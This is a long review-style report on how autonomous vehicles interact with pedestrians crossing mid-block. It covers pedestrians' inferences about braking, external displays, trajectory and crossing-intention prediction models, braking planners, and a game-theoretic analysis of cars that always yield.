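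Suppose the pedestrian observes exactly −0.5. With the spread Tzigieras fitted to the data, S is 0.40 and N is 0.35. The new belief is (0.5 × 0.40) ÷ (0.5 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.35), which is 0.20 ÷ 0.375, or 53 per cent. A second identical observation raises it to 56 per cent, and after ten it is close to 80 per cent.

A single observation changes a pedestrian's belief about whether a car is stopping very little, because it is almost as consistent with a car that is keeping its speed. The pedestrian needs many observations, which could explain why people recognised early braking more easily, since they had more time to watch the car slow down.

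The model ranked the average beliefs fairly well, with a correlation of 0.88, but its typical error was about 20 percentage points. It did worst on cars that kept their speed. For those cars the rate of change of tau is always −1, so the model predicts the same falling belief at 25 km/h as at 55 km/h. It cannot reproduce the participants' mistaken belief that the slow car was stopping.

Tzigieras therefore added a second source of belief. People also expect a driver to do whatever benefits the driver most, perhaps before they see any braking. A driver who is slow or far away loses little by giving way, so stopping would seem likely. The combined model matched the average beliefs almost perfectly, and did so again in a second experiment that included new speeds and manoeuvres.

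The second experiment makes it less likely that the model only fits the quirks of one dataset. But both experiments asked people for their beliefs in a laboratory, and the first showed that people can hold a strong belief without crossing. An AV would need to use the model to predict whether a particular pedestrian will step out, rather than what pedestrians believe on average. If that worked, the AV could choose how to brake based partly on how quickly a pedestrian would understand it.

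### Lights and symbols on the outside of the car

An AV could use an external display as well as braking. Google's *Pedestrian notifications* (2015), a patent with a 2012 priority date, covers signs, lights and sounds that tell pedestrians what a self-driving car is going to do. By 2018, Ford was trying blinking lights above the windscreen and Drive.ai was testing screens with English text, according to Axios' *AV rollouts advancing, but their signals remain a work in progress* (2018). The industry had no common standard for such signals.

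*Pedestrian Behavior Interacting with Autonomous Vehicles during Unmarked Midblock Multilane Crossings* compared waiting on roads with and without medians, and also tested coloured lights on AVs. In virtual reality, 50 participants crossed an unmarked four-lane road to fetch food from a restaurant while AVs drove past at up to 20 mph (32 km/h). A yellow light meant that the vehicle had detected the pedestrian and would slow down if they walked towards its path or drive on if they stayed at the kerb. A red light meant that it had no time to stop. In some trials, groups of vehicles with blue lights drove past without stopping for anyone.

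The yellow light shortened the wait at the kerb by 1.8 seconds and the wait in the middle of the road by 1.6 seconds, compared with vehicles that behaved the same way without lights. When some vehicles showed blue, people waited 2.1 seconds longer at the kerb than with yellow alone, but only 0.3 seconds longer than with no lights, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The abstract's claim that yellow and blue together lengthened the wait is therefore true mainly in comparison with yellow. The blue vehicles also drove differently and did not stop, which could explain the longer wait even if the light itself had no effect.

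The yellow result is easier to interpret because only the light changed. Yellow meant just that the vehicle had detected the pedestrian and might give way. People who had encountered slow automated vehicles in Europe rated detection highest among the messages.

### Objections to external displays

The participants understood the lights because the researchers had taught them what the colours meant and checked their understanding before letting them begin. Someone seeing a yellow light on the street for the first time could take it as a warning to stay back. Supporters of displays reply that people learn, and Yang and colleagues cite several experiments in which pedestrians decided faster and felt safer after repeated encounters with an unfamiliar display. But those participants saw the same display each time, and learning will be slower if every company uses its own.

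Displays also have to work when several people are at the roadside. Another person, for whom the car has not planned to stop, might also see a "walk" symbol meant for someone else. Researchers have hardly tested this. A review of 31 virtual reality studies, which the four-lane paper cites, found that 94 per cent involved one pedestrian and one AV. A display that describes the car's action, such as "stopping", avoids part of the problem because it is true for everyone who sees it, but each person still has to work out whether the car will stop before it reaches them.

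A more serious difficulty is that a car stopped in the near lane can truthfully signal that it is giving way while another vehicle, perhaps hidden behind it, approaches in the next lane. In the four-lane experiment, each vehicle had its own lights, which helps only if all the vehicles are AVs. On a real road, most of the others would have human drivers and no display. This danger, which also exists when a human driver waves someone across, is a reason to avoid any signal that looks like permission to cross the whole road.

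Another worry is that people will watch the display and stop checking the car. Tian and colleagues cite experiments in which a display's effect depended on the car's distance and braking, which suggests that adults do not follow the display blindly. Children may, because the four-lane paper describes an experiment in which they relied entirely on displays when deciding to cross. Yang and colleagues also mention that people turned their heads less once they were used to a display. That could reflect confidence or carelessness, and it would be a bad habit on a road with other traffic.

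A simpler argument is that displays are unnecessary, because pedestrians rarely use explicit signals today and most crossed normally in front of the hidden drivers at Stanford. Tian and colleagues still see a use for displays where a car's movement is ambiguous, as with their slow car. This seems the best argument for displays, but they must match what the car is doing and cannot make up for braking that comes too late.

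### What robotaxis show today

Waymo's cars display several messages on their roofs. Waymo (2023) describes icons on the dome that show other road users when a passenger is getting in or out. SPEEDA Edge, an industry research service, reports that the company has also introduced symbols for crossings. One shows pedestrians that the car is yielding to them, and another shows drivers that it has stopped for someone on foot. The second could reduce the danger from cars in other lanes if drivers notice it and know what it means. Waymo is trying not to make the symbols look like orders, which is consistent with the argument that a car should describe its own action instead of directing the pedestrian.

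In October 2026, the US regulator NHTSA proposed steady cyan lights on the front, sides and rear of self-driving vehicles, as O'Neill (2026) reports in *The NHTSA Wants Custom Lights To Identify Driverless Cars*. The lights would be optional, but vehicles that had them would have to keep them on whenever they were operating. A common colour would solve part of the learning problem, but the lights would show only that the car was driverless, not whether it was going to stop. They might encourage risky crossings by people who expect robotaxis to brake.

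A dispute in San Francisco's Noe Valley illustrates how little a display may matter when the car's movement is alarming. Maxwell (2026), in *Father Says Waymo Car Nearly Hit Toddler Who Fell In Noe Valley*, reported on 1 September that a two-year-old girl fell while crossing Sanchez Street with her father, Ben Fisher. They were in a crosswalk at a junction, not mid-block. According to Fisher, a Waymo car that had been waiting at a stop sign began to move just as she stumbled. He rushed forward with her stroller to get between the car and his daughter, and the car stopped about 13 feet (4 m) away.

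Waymo says that its sensors had detected them both and that the car had already stopped before Fisher pushed the stroller in front of it. Fisher said he believed his daughter could easily have been killed.

Four metres is more than the 2.5 m at which the simulated car stopped in Leeds, and it is enough for a hard stop from walking pace or slightly faster. But the Leeds participants had watched a car slow down, while Fisher had just seen one set off towards his child. He said the car displayed its symbol for yielding to pedestrians, but he did not wait to see whether it would yield.

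## The Toronto trajectory experiment: predicting the path across the road

Once a pedestrian steps off the kerb, the AV has to predict where they will be over the next few seconds. Most people walk straight across, but some stop, run, turn back or, like the girl in Noe Valley, fall. For their 2021 paper, Kalatian and Farooq built a neural network to predict the pedestrian's path, but they first had to find enough crossings to train it on.

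### Few mid-block crossings in the public datasets

Several AV developers have published recordings from their cars for researchers. Kalatian and Farooq searched three of these collections (Lyft, Waymo and nuScenes) and Pedestrian Intention Estimation (PIE), which has more than six hours of video from a car in Toronto.

They filtered the first three for mid-block crossings. A pedestrian had to come within 50 m of the car, appear first on one side of it and then on the other, and cross its path at a wide angle while the car drove roughly straight. Lyft's 2.5 hours of driving yielded 20 candidates, but the researchers watched the video and found that none was a mid-block crossing. Of Waymo's 23,056 pedestrians, 55 passed the filters. In nuScenes, 200 of 8,143 passed, but some of those were in parking lots or private driveways. PIE already had labels for the type of crossing, and 47 of its 517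 pedestrians who crossed did so mid-block without signals.

The filters would also have discarded anyone who stepped into the road, saw the car and went back to the same kerb, because that person would never appear on both sides of the road. The nuScenes sample that Al-Haideri and Farooq used has the same gap.

Kalatian and Farooq therefore used data from the virtual reality experiment they had used to study waiting times. It contained 3,276 crossings, about 70 times as many as PIE. The crossings were less varied than this total suggests, because at most 180 people produced them, each crossing the same kind of marked crosswalk many times in front of cars that braked for them.

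### How the model works

The model makes a prediction in four steps:

1. It takes the pedestrian's recent positions, head direction and distance from the approaching vehicle, recorded every tenth of a second.
2. A recurrent network goes through these measurements in order and updates an internal memory at each step. Adjustable "gates" control how much of the old memory it keeps and how much new information it adds. This design, called long short-term memory (LSTM), dates from 1997.
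3. The model adds the context, which stays the same throughout a crossing: road type, lane width, speed limit, traffic flow, weather and time of day.
4. Further layers combine the two kinds of information and produce the pedestrian's future positions.

Training adjusts the network to minimize the squared distance between predicted and actual positions. Kalatian and Farooq used only inputs that an AV could measure, whereas their waiting-time model had relied on facts such as car ownership.

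Head direction improved predictions when the network had little other information. A network without context, given only one second of positions, predicted the next two seconds with an error of 0.43 m on validation data, the data used to choose between versions of a model. The error fell to 0.31 m with head direction added, 0.39 m with distance to the vehicle, and 0.28 m with both. In the network that also had the context, adding head direction on its own did not improve predictions on this task.

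### What the context added

In one set of tests, the model received the first 30, 50 or 70 per cent of a crossing and predicted the rest. The table gives the root mean square error (the square root of the average squared error) on crossings held back for the final test.

| Share of the road already crossed | Error without context | Error with context | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.331 m | 0.328 m | 0.7% |
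| 50% | 0.302 m | 0.283 m | 6% |
| 70% | 0.280 m | 0.233 m | 17% |

The paper's text gives a 2 per cent improvement for the first case, but the errors in its table differ by only 0.7 per cent, or about 2 mm. Context therefore added almost nothing early in the crossing, when predictions are most useful to a vehicle. In a second set of tests, where the model used the last one or two seconds of movement to predict the next one or two, context reduced the error by 7 to 12 per cent.

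Even these gains are uncertain. On the validation data, the network without context did better in all three cases in the table. Kalatian and Farooq suggest that the context made the model rely less on past movement, which helped it on new crossings. But the test errors in these cases were two to six times as large as the validation errors, and they do not explain why. With a gap that size, the ranking of the two models could change again on another sample.

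The researchers did not compare their network with the simplest forecast, which assumes that a person keeps walking at the same speed and in the same direction. In Tempe, that forecast would have predicted the collision almost four seconds before it happened.

Kalatian and Farooq also tested the model on real video, using the 47 PIE crossings. Adding context reduced the error of two-second predictions from 79 to 45 pixels on validation data. PIE has no distance measurements, so nobody can convert these errors to metres. They trained the model afresh for this test, so the result suggests that the design works on street video but does not show that people wearing a headset walk as they do on a street.

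Predictions were worse in snow, in faster or denser traffic, and on roads with a median. In the paper's sample paths, the model did worst on people who walked fast.

### Watching longer leaves less time to brake

The errors in the table fall as the model sees more of the crossing, but the car also gets closer. Suppose a pedestrian walks at 1.4 m/s across a road 6 m wide, with one lane in each direction. A car in the far lane is travelling at 50 km/h and is 50 m away at the first step. If it keeps its speed, it will arrive while the pedestrian is in its path. The next table allows half a second for the brakes to respond.

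| Share of the road already crossed | Time since the first step | Distance left to the car | Braking needed to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.3 s | 32 m | 3.8 m/s² |
| 50% | 2.1 s | 20 m | 7.3 m/s² |
| 70% | 3.0 s | 8 m | Cannot stop |

When the pedestrian is 30 per cent of the way across, the car can still stop with firm braking. At 50 per cent, stopping would take slightly more than the 7 m/s² of a hard stop, although slowing down might still let the pedestrian get clear. The prediction at 70 per cent is the most accurate, but it comes too late. A car in the near lane has even less time.

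The later predictions have smaller errors partly because less of the path remains. The model has 4.2 m of walking left to predict when the pedestrian has crossed 30 per cent of this road, and only 1.8 m at 70 per cent. In practice, an AV would update its predictions continuously, but it would have to start braking based on the early, less accurate ones.

### What an average error hides

If a pedestrian changes speed or direction, the prediction can be wrong by much more than 0.3 m, and even by more than the 1.8 m width of a car. If the model predicts that someone will walk on at 1.4 m/s and that person stops, the prediction is wrong by 2.8 m after two seconds. If the person starts running at 3 m/s, it is wrong by 3.2 m. If the person turns back, the error is even larger.

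Such cases can almost disappear in the average. If 99 predictions are wrong by 0.2 m and one is wrong by 2.4 m, the root mean square error is 0.31 m. It would be the same if every prediction were wrong by 0.31 m, but a vehicle could handle those errors much more easily by leaving a little extra room.

*Comparing Utility of Inertial, Occupancy, Semantic, and Intent Information* (2026), a paper on human movement during daily tasks, reports the same skewed pattern of errors. The paper gives separate results for turning, speeding up and slowing down because straight, steady walking is much easier to predict. Kalatian and Farooq do not separate their results this way.

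Another solution is to give large errors more weight in training. *Safety-oriented pedestrian trajectory prediction at urban intersections* (Avineri, Gil and Aperstein, 2026) used drone recordings of a junction without signals in Aachen, Germany, with a zebra crossing and three places where people cross informally. Its LSTM used 1.6 seconds of movement to predict the next 2.4. In training, errors above 1 m counted 20 per cent more. The model's inputs also included where the pedestrian was crossing and how soon each nearby vehicle would hit the pedestrian if both kept moving as they were.

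The average error fell by only 12 per cent, from 0.210 to 0.184 m, but the number of predictions that were wrong by more than 1 m on average fell by about 57 per cent. Two models with similar average errors can therefore differ greatly in how often they make large ones. Large errors in the final position, after 2.4 seconds, fell by only about 25 per cent. The data come from a single junction, and a drone overhead can see people whom a parked car would hide from a vehicle.

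Some studies have a model predict several paths and score only the one closest to what the pedestrian did. *Eye Gaze-Informed and Context-Aware Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction in Shared Spaces* (2026), a virtual reality study of 51 people walking near automated shuttles, reports scores for both the best of 20 paths and the single most likely one. The best-of-20 score is of limited use for judging safety because a vehicle has to act before it is clear which of the 20 is right.

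### Predicting whether someone will cross: scores in 2026

Much of the newer research is on a simpler problem, predicting only whether a pedestrian will cross. The usual test datasets are PIE and JAAD (Joint Attention in Autonomous Driving), and JAAD consists of 346 short clips from North America and Europe. A model is given 16 video frames, about half a second, and predicts whether the person will cross one to two seconds later.

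*TrajFusionNet+* (Landry and Akhloufi, 2026) compares models published since 2020. Its own model uses transformers, a newer kind of network than the LSTM. It predicts two seconds of the pedestrian's path, draws that path on the video images, and combines it with the layout of the scene to predict whether the person will cross. Two other models are ADAPT, from *Adaptive Cross-Modal Fusion with Sparse Attention for Pedestrian Crossing Intention Prediction* (2026), and the one in *MTF-Net* (2026).

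Accuracy, the share of correct answers, can make these models look better than they are because most of the pedestrians do not cross. The F1 score leaves out correct predictions that a pedestrian will not cross. It combines recall (the share of actual crossings that the model predicted) with precision (the share of predicted crossings that happened), and a perfect score is 1.

| Model | PIE accuracy | PIE F1 | JAAD accuracy | JAAD F1 |
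|---|---|---|---|---|
| SF-GRU (2020) | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.65 |
| TrajFusionNet+ (2026) | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.73 |
| ADAPT (2026) | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.76 |
| MTF-Net (2026) | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.89 |

On PIE, TrajFusionNet+ misses 12 of every 100 crossings, and 14 of every 100 crossings it predicts do not happen. Most of the progress came early. One model in Landry and Akhloufi's comparison reached an F1 of 0.86 on PIE in 2022.

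JAAD scores depend heavily on which pedestrians a study includes. ADAPT's accuracy is 0.91 on the full set but 0.74 on the smaller group with behaviour labels, though its F1 is higher on that group, at 0.83. MTF-Net's JAAD scores probably come from a different selection of pedestrians or a different procedure than those of TrajFusionNet+, because *MTF-Net* gives the previous best F1 as 0.88, while the highest in Landry and Akhloufi's table is 0.77.

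The models are also less accurate when they have to work on more than one dataset. When Landry and Akhloufi trained TrajFusionNet+ on PIE and JAAD together, its F1 fell to 0.77 on PIE and 0.65 on JAAD. Part of the fall came from leaving out the car's speed, which JAAD does not record as a number. Landry and Akhloufi think the models also overfit, learning peculiarities of one dataset that do not hold elsewhere.

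In *NightSteps* (2026), people who said they held a driving licence watched night-time video from six cities and judged 115 potential crossings. They were right 88 per cent of the time, with an F1 of 0.80. The best models score higher than that on PIE, but PIE consists of clear-weather video from one city, so this doesn't show that they would beat people at night.

None of these scores measures mid-block crossings separately. By Kalatian and Farooq's count, unsignalised mid-block crossings make up 9 per cent of the crossings in PIE. A model could miss every one of them and still correctly predict 91 per cent of all crossings, more than TrajFusionNet+ does now.

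Al-Haideri and Farooq's 58 per cent accuracy in predicting changes of walking speed is still the closest thing to a mid-block result from real AV recordings. They also found that people tended to speed up when the approaching vehicle was growing quickly in their view, perhaps to get out of its way. Software designed to predict that a threatened pedestrian will stop would be wrong about these people. The pattern is tentative, though, because the model is so weak and the pedestrians were so few.

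### Looking further ahead with vision-language models

One to two seconds of warning is often not enough. Vinkestijn and You (2026), in *GLANCE-LT*, calculate that a surprised human driver needs 2.5 to 3.4 seconds to stop from 30 to 70 km/h. So they tried to predict crossings up to four seconds ahead using a vision-language model, an AI system that takes images as well as text and answers in words.

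The software arranges eight frames from half a second of video in a grid and draws a red box round the pedestrian. The accompanying text gives the car's recent speed and lists seven things to check, including where the person is looking, whether there is a crosswalk or traffic light, and whether anyone else is crossing. The model has to answer yes or no, and the software uses the probability the model assigns to each word. It then takes a weighted average of this result and that of a conventional model that tracks the pedestrian's movement.

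On PIE, the combination had an F1 of 0.73 at three seconds and 0.66 at four. The movement model alone scored 0.68 and 0.62, and the vision-language model alone scored 0.58 and 0.55. These figures are somewhat inflated, because Vinkestijn and You used half of the test data to set the weights and the threshold for a "yes".

The test on JAAD was harder, since the models had trained only on PIE. The score was the chance that a model ranks a random person who crosses above a random person who does not, so guessing scores 0.5. At three and four seconds, the movement models did about as well as guessing. The vision-language model did better, at 0.57 and 0.63, but those scores are far too low for deciding when to brake. The four-second test also had only 59 samples.

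Vinkestijn and You's analysis of PIE helps explain why movement is a poor guide so early. Four seconds ahead, 38 per cent of the people who would cross were moving towards the road, and so were 30 per cent of those who would not. Head direction separated the groups better, with 73 per cent of those who would cross turning their heads to the road, against 37 per cent of those who would not. If 27 per cent of pedestrians are going to cross, as in this test, a turned head raises the probability of crossing to 42 per cent. The effect is bigger than in the earlier example of people at a kerb, which assumed that 80 per cent of those who stay also look. Some of the people in PIE who don't cross are simply walking along the sidewalk, and they have less reason to look at the road.

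The car's own speed was the most influential item in the text. When Vinkestijn and You retrained the vision-language model without it, F1 at four seconds fell from 0.55 to 0.38. Leaving out the instruction to check the head made no difference, perhaps because the images still showed the head. TrajFusionNet+'s F1 on PIE was also lower without the car's speed, at 0.81 instead of 0.87.

This could be a serious problem for an AV because the human driving the car that recorded PIE may already have been slowing down for the pedestrian. If so, the models were partly picking up the driver's prediction, which isn't available to an AV that is still deciding whether to brake. Tests in which the car's speed cannot reveal what the driver expects would show how much of the models' accuracy remains.

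Other researchers have tried vision-language models without special training, as *Seeing Beyond Frames* (2025) did with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. In *Decoding Pedestrian Crossing Intention from Egocentric Vision via Vision Language Models* (2026), models without such training did worse than a specialised one, but after training on examples the best of them beat it by 9 per cent in accuracy. That study used virtual reality video from the pedestrian's viewpoint, and adding the pedestrian's eye gaze improved the predictions further, but a vehicle has access to neither.

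### Creating rare crossings in simulation

Close calls are rare in recordings and dangerous to stage, so several groups have produced them artificially. For *JaywalkerVR*, Mukoya, Weng and colleagues (2024) had 80 people in virtual reality headsets act out four situations. They crossed a two-lane road away from a crosswalk while cars came from both directions, walked around parked cars, crossed at a four-way stop, and passed the entrance to a parking lot. Participants moved by walking, so the recordings include hesitation and head movements that a keyboard or joystick would not capture.

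The researchers further trained a prediction model, already trained on nuScenes, on these 572 scenes. They tested it on real nuScenes recordings in which pedestrians and vehicles interacted closely. The average error fell by 10.7 per cent, from 1.27 to 1.13 m. The "collision rate" fell by 4.9 per cent. This rate counts predicted paths that run into each other, which is a sign of unrealistic predictions, and does not directly measure crashes.

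The extra training raised the average error on ordinary nuScenes scenes by 17 per cent, from 1.23 to 1.44 m. Mukoya and colleagues argue that the difficult scenes matter more. That is reasonable for safety, but an AV spends most of its time in ordinary traffic, where worse predictions could make it brake for people who are not going to cross. Training on both kinds of scene together might avoid some of the added error.

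Pu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Realistic Safety-Critical Scenarios for Vehicle-Pedestrian Interactions*, produced far more data. They trained simulated drivers and pedestrians on 336 real near-conflicts, trained them further in a simulator, and recorded 198,157 encounters. They report that people could not tell the simulated evasive moves from real ones. But all the encounters take place at two intersections, so none are mid-block crossings. Many of them may also be versions of the same few reactions, because the only real behaviour behind them comes from the 336 near-conflicts.

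In September 2026, Wang and colleagues published a simulated pedestrian that sometimes turns back to the kerb. The filters on public datasets tend to remove this behaviour. In 6,000 simulated crossings, the pedestrian abandoned attempts more often as traffic became denser, and it ran or stepped backwards more often when a vehicle was less than five seconds away.

Real pedestrians also retreat more in dense traffic, but Wang and colleagues did not show that the simulated pedestrian turns back as often as people do, or at the same moment. An AV developer could use the model to test whether a vehicle copes when someone turns back in front of it, but not to estimate how often that will happen. On a map the model had not trained on, vehicles hit the simulated pedestrian in 9.5 per cent of trials, up from 7.5 per cent. Wang and colleagues list jaywalking among the situations the model does not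 yet cover.

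## Vehicle response: when to brake, and what happens if the car always yields

An AV must decide many times a second whether to brake for a pedestrian, usually before it can reliably predict what the pedestrian will do. Braking for everyone near the kerb wastes time, but waiting for certainty can mean braking too late. The right balance also depends on how pedestrians react, because they may step out more often once they know the car will stop.

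### A braking policy learned from recorded pedestrians

Vasquez and Farooq (2019), in *Multi-Objective Autonomous Braking System Using Naturalistic Dataset*, trained a simulated car on crossings from the Toronto virtual reality experiment. The car started 160 m from the pedestrian at 40 km/h and could only brake. At each time step, the software received the pedestrian's relative position, speed and head direction, and the car's speed, and chose a braking intensity between 0 and 1.

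The software learned by reinforcement learning, trying to keep the total of three penalties as low as possible:

- 0.1 × the car's speed in m/s, if there was a collision. Any time the car came within 3 m of the crossing point while the pedestrian was crossing counted as one.
- 0.01 × the car's speed, at every time step.
- 0.01 × the braking intensity × the jerk (how quickly the braking changes), at every time step.

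Because the first penalty grows with speed, braking reduces it even when the car can no longer avoid a collision. Uber's software in Tempe lacked this incentive to brake. Vasquez and Farooq added the second penalty to stop the car from risking an attempt to pass before the pedestrian stepped off the curb. The third is for the passengers' comfort.

They trained the car on 1,856 recorded crossings and tested it on another 464, with no collisions. They also trained a version without the jerk penalty. In the example they show, both versions began to brake at the same moment, but the one with the penalty built up its braking more gradually and produced half as much jerk on average.

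The comfort result is plausible, although the detailed comparison covers only one crossing. The safety result is weak evidence, because the version without the jerk penalty also had no collisions. Vasquez and Farooq expected this, since the car had ample time to stop in every trial. A comfortable stop from 40 km/h takes about 36 m, and the car had 160 m.

The weights also penalize the car as much for ten time steps at a given speed as for hitting someone at that speed. If a step lasts a tenth of a second, as in the recordings, driving the whole 160 m at 40 km/h adds up to a penalty of 16 points, and a collision at the end adds 1.1. The car gets no reward for making progress, and the trial ends when it stops, so the best policy under these rules is probably close to stopping gently for everyone, whether or not they are going to cross.

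Two other simplifications make the task easier than real driving. First, the software received exact measurements and never failed to detect a pedestrian. Second, the pedestrians were recordings of participants reacting to cars they saw in their headsets. In training, these recorded movements stayed the same whatever the new car did, so the car couldn't learn that slowing down early might encourage someone to cross, or that a person might stop or jump back if it came too fast. Vasquez and Farooq suggest adding sensor errors, several pedestrians and an accelerator in later work.

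### Slowing down before the pedestrian's intention is clear

A planner can instead explicitly estimate the probability that a person will step out, and update it as they turn their head or move towards the kerb. It compares several braking plans, scoring each for the case where the person steps out and the case where they stay. The car then carries out the first fraction of a second of the best plan and repeats the calculation with new sensor data.

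Braking gently and early can let a car stop in time while adding little delay. In the earlier example, a car travelling at 50 km/h is 20 m away when someone steps off the kerb, and even with hard braking it reaches the crossing line at about 12 km/h. If the car had started slowing at a gentle 1 m/s² while the person was still on the kerb, a second and a half before the first step, it would be 21 m away and travelling at 45 km/h when they stepped off. A hard stop would then end 4 m before the line. If the person stayed on the kerb, the car could speed up again at the same rate and would lose only 0.16 seconds.

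The planner should slow down early if

probability of stepping out × harm that early braking would prevent > cost of early braking

The car should weigh the probability that the person will step out in the second or so when it is dangerously close. This is much smaller than the probability that they will cross at all, because most people let a close car go by. But a collision would do great harm. If it is as bad as ten hours of delay, which is probably far too low an estimate, then losing 0.16 seconds to prevent it is worthwhile even if only one person in 200,000 steps out at the wrong moment.

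A full stop causes a longer delay. Braking comfortably from 50 km/h, waiting 4 seconds and accelerating again adds about 11 seconds to the trip. On the same valuation, stopping is worthwhile if more than about one person in 3,300 would otherwise step out and be in danger. A car that gives reasonable weight to injuries will therefore slow a little for almost anyone near the kerb, and stop for many people who were never going to cross. Ten such stops in a kilometre would reduce its average speed from 50 to 20 km/h.

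A car can avoid much of this delay by slowing down just enough to arrive later, without stopping. Chen and colleagues simulated a "soft yield" strategy that Schroeder and colleagues had developed from recordings of an instrumented car. The car brakes briefly and then coasts, reaching the crossing just as the pedestrian gets to the other side. In the simulation, the car is 30 m away and travelling at 18 km/h when the pedestrian starts to cross a 9 m road, which takes 6.4 seconds at 1.4 m/s. Under the strategy's formula, the car brakes at about 0.4 m/s² for one second and then coasts, which delays it by only 0.4 seconds.

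The strategy works only if the pedestrian keeps walking. If they slow down or drop something, the car has to brake again. The Leeds experiments suggest that pedestrians would have trouble noticing such gentle braking, so some might wait for a car that was slowing to pass behind them.

### A simulator study of intention-aware braking

In *Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Decision-Making*, Varga, Brand and colleagues (2025) let 25 people interact with a planner that responded to them in real time. Participants stood in a dark room with a street projected on one wall while trackers recorded their movements. They held down a button for as long as they wanted to cross in front of the car.

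The planner predicts the pedestrian's walking speed with a simple formula:

predicted speed = normal speed ÷ (1 + e^(c − lead))

The lead is how many seconds earlier than the car the pedestrian would reach the point where their paths cross, and c represents the pedestrian's caution. If the lead equals c, the formula predicts half the normal speed. It predicts 88 per cent if the lead is two seconds longer than c, and 12 per cent if it is two seconds shorter. The planner then looks for the accelerations that best balance a smooth ride, the car's desired speed and distance from the pedestrian, while keeping a required minimum distance.

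The planner represents the pedestrian's intention as a number from 0 to 1 and multiplies both the weight on distance and the minimum distance by it. If the number is 0.3, both are 30 per cent of their normal values. Once the pedestrian is in the zone where a collision could happen, the planner uses the full values.

If a car waits for a hesitant pedestrian, neither may move. To prevent this deadlock, the planner reduces the intention value while the person stands still, so that the car eventually goes. After t seconds, the value has fallen to 0.9^(Kt) of its original level, where K is a constant the designers choose. If K is 1, it falls to 59 per cent after five seconds and 35 per cent after ten.

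Varga and colleagues compared this planner with a simpler rule-based system that also used the button, and with a cautious car that ignored it. The cautious car stopped for anyone near the edge of the road, waited for a set time and then moved off carefully. In the two situations they analysed, participants had to change their minds late, either to go first or to let the car go. The table gives the average time until either the participant or the car had cleared the crossing, along with participants' opinions.

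| | Cautious car | Rule-based system | Predictive planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian decides late to go first | 28.5 s | 18.9 s | 27.5 s |
| Pedestrian decides late to let the car go | 29.7 s | 16.1 s | 17.2 s |
| Average rating out of 15 | 7.0 | 11.0 | 10.0 |
| Participants who preferred it | 5 | 14 | 5 |

(One participant could not remember which car was which, so the preferences add up to 24.)

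The study supports taking the pedestrian's intention into account, but not using the more complicated predictive planner to do so. The planner did not resolve the encounters significantly faster than the simple rules, and far fewer people preferred it. When pedestrians decided late to go first, the planner was on average only a second faster than the cautious car. Some of its encounters took an extremely long time because the pedestrian hesitated in the road and the car kept adjusting its speed. Varga and colleagues expect the planner to be more useful with several road users, but they did not test this.

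The time saved also depends on how long the designers made the cautious car wait. The faster systems left smaller safety margins. Average time to collision fell from about 42 seconds to 8, although this exaggerates the change because a stationary car has a very long time to collision. A measure of the braking needed to stay safe rose from 1.9 to about 3 m/s² when pedestrians let the car go. One participant who preferred the cautious car felt safest with it.

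The button detected intention perfectly, which no AV can do. If a real detector wrongly gave an intention of 0, the planner would ignore both its distance weight and its minimum distance until the pedestrian was already in danger. The car might still have time to stop at the low speeds for which Varga and colleagues designed the planner, but at 50 km/h it often would not. Reducing the intention value during a wait is also risky, because some people stand still to make sure the car has stopped. An older person, for example, may take ten seconds to feel safe and still intend to cross.

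### Crossing as a game of chicken

All these planners treat the pedestrian's habits as fixed. In *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities*, Millard-Ball (2018) uses game theory to examine how those habits would change if cars always yielded. He compares crossing a road to chicken, a game in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. Each player does best if the other gives way, and both do worst if neither gives way.

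In *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), a summary for city planners, Millard-Ball argues that pedestrians normally give way today, even where they have priority, because they have more to lose in a collision and the driver might be drunk or distracted. An AV is neither, and it obeys the law, so pedestrians could cross "with impunity" as long as the car can see them and has enough distance to stop.

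A pedestrian's payoff from crossing depends heavily on the car's reliability. Suppose a pedestrian gains 1 point by crossing at once instead of waiting for the car to pass, and loses 1,000 points in a collision.

| | Car yields | Car keeps going |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian steps out | 1 | −1,000 |
| Pedestrian waits | 0 | 0 |

If the car yields with probability q, stepping out is worth q − 1,000 × (1 − q) on average, which is positive only if q is above 1,000 ÷ 1,001, or about 99.9 per cent.

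A pedestrian who steps out loses 1 point on average if one driver in 500 fails to stop (q is 99.8 per cent), but gains 0.9 points if one AV in 10,000 fails to stop. This small difference changes the pedestrian's best choice, even though both vehicles nearly always stop.

The threshold depends on how bad a collision is assumed to be. If death or serious injury is a million times worse than a short wait, q has to be above 99.9999 per cent, and even the AV that fails to yield once in 10,000 times is not reliable enough. The calculation treats every failure to yield as a collision, although a pedestrian can often stop or step back. People probably don't estimate such small probabilities. Someone who has seen a hundred robotaxis stop may just assume that the next one will.

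In game theory, a Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. The two obvious equilibria in Chicken are for the pedestrian to cross while the car yields, and for the pedestrian to wait while the car goes. If the car always yields, the pedestrian does best by crossing. The car could discourage people from stepping out only if they believed it might not stop. With the payoffs above, it would have to keep going slightly more than once in 1,001 encounters, which no company could responsibly program.

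Pedestrians also have to know which kind of car is coming. According to The Drive's *Pedestrians Could Bully Self-Driving Cars Into Traffic Jam Hell*, Millard-Ball recognises that AVs will arrive gradually, and people who can't tell them from human-driven cars may keep waiting. That uncertainty protects an AV that looks like any other car, but many robotaxis are easy to recognise by their sensors, and the cyan lights that NHTSA has proposed would make them even easier to spot.

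Pedestrians may quickly learn how automated cars behave once they can recognise them. Scientific American's *How Pedestrians Will Defeat Autonomous Vehicles* describes how residents of Rome walk calmly through traffic that makes tourists hesitate, because they know how local drivers behave. A robotaxi fleet should be easier to learn, since thousands of cars run the same software. But an update can change how all of them behave at once, and pedestrians may not find out until they step off the kerb.

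### How long an always-yielding car would wait

The delay to the car depends greatly on how many people cross. Suppose that pedestrians arrive at one place at random and none of them waits for the car, which is the extreme case of Millard-Ball's prediction. The car's average wait is then

(e^(λT) − 1) ÷ λ − T

where λ is the number of pedestrians arriving per second and T is the number of seconds for which each of them keeps the car waiting. Chen and colleagues also assume random arrivals, and cite a peak flow of about 250 pedestrians an hour around a campus.

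The first column of waits in the table is for a car that stays stopped until the whole 9 m road is empty, which makes T 6.4 seconds. The second is for a car that goes as soon as its own path is clear. In the earlier example, a pedestrian starting from the near kerb takes 2.9 seconds to get out of that path.

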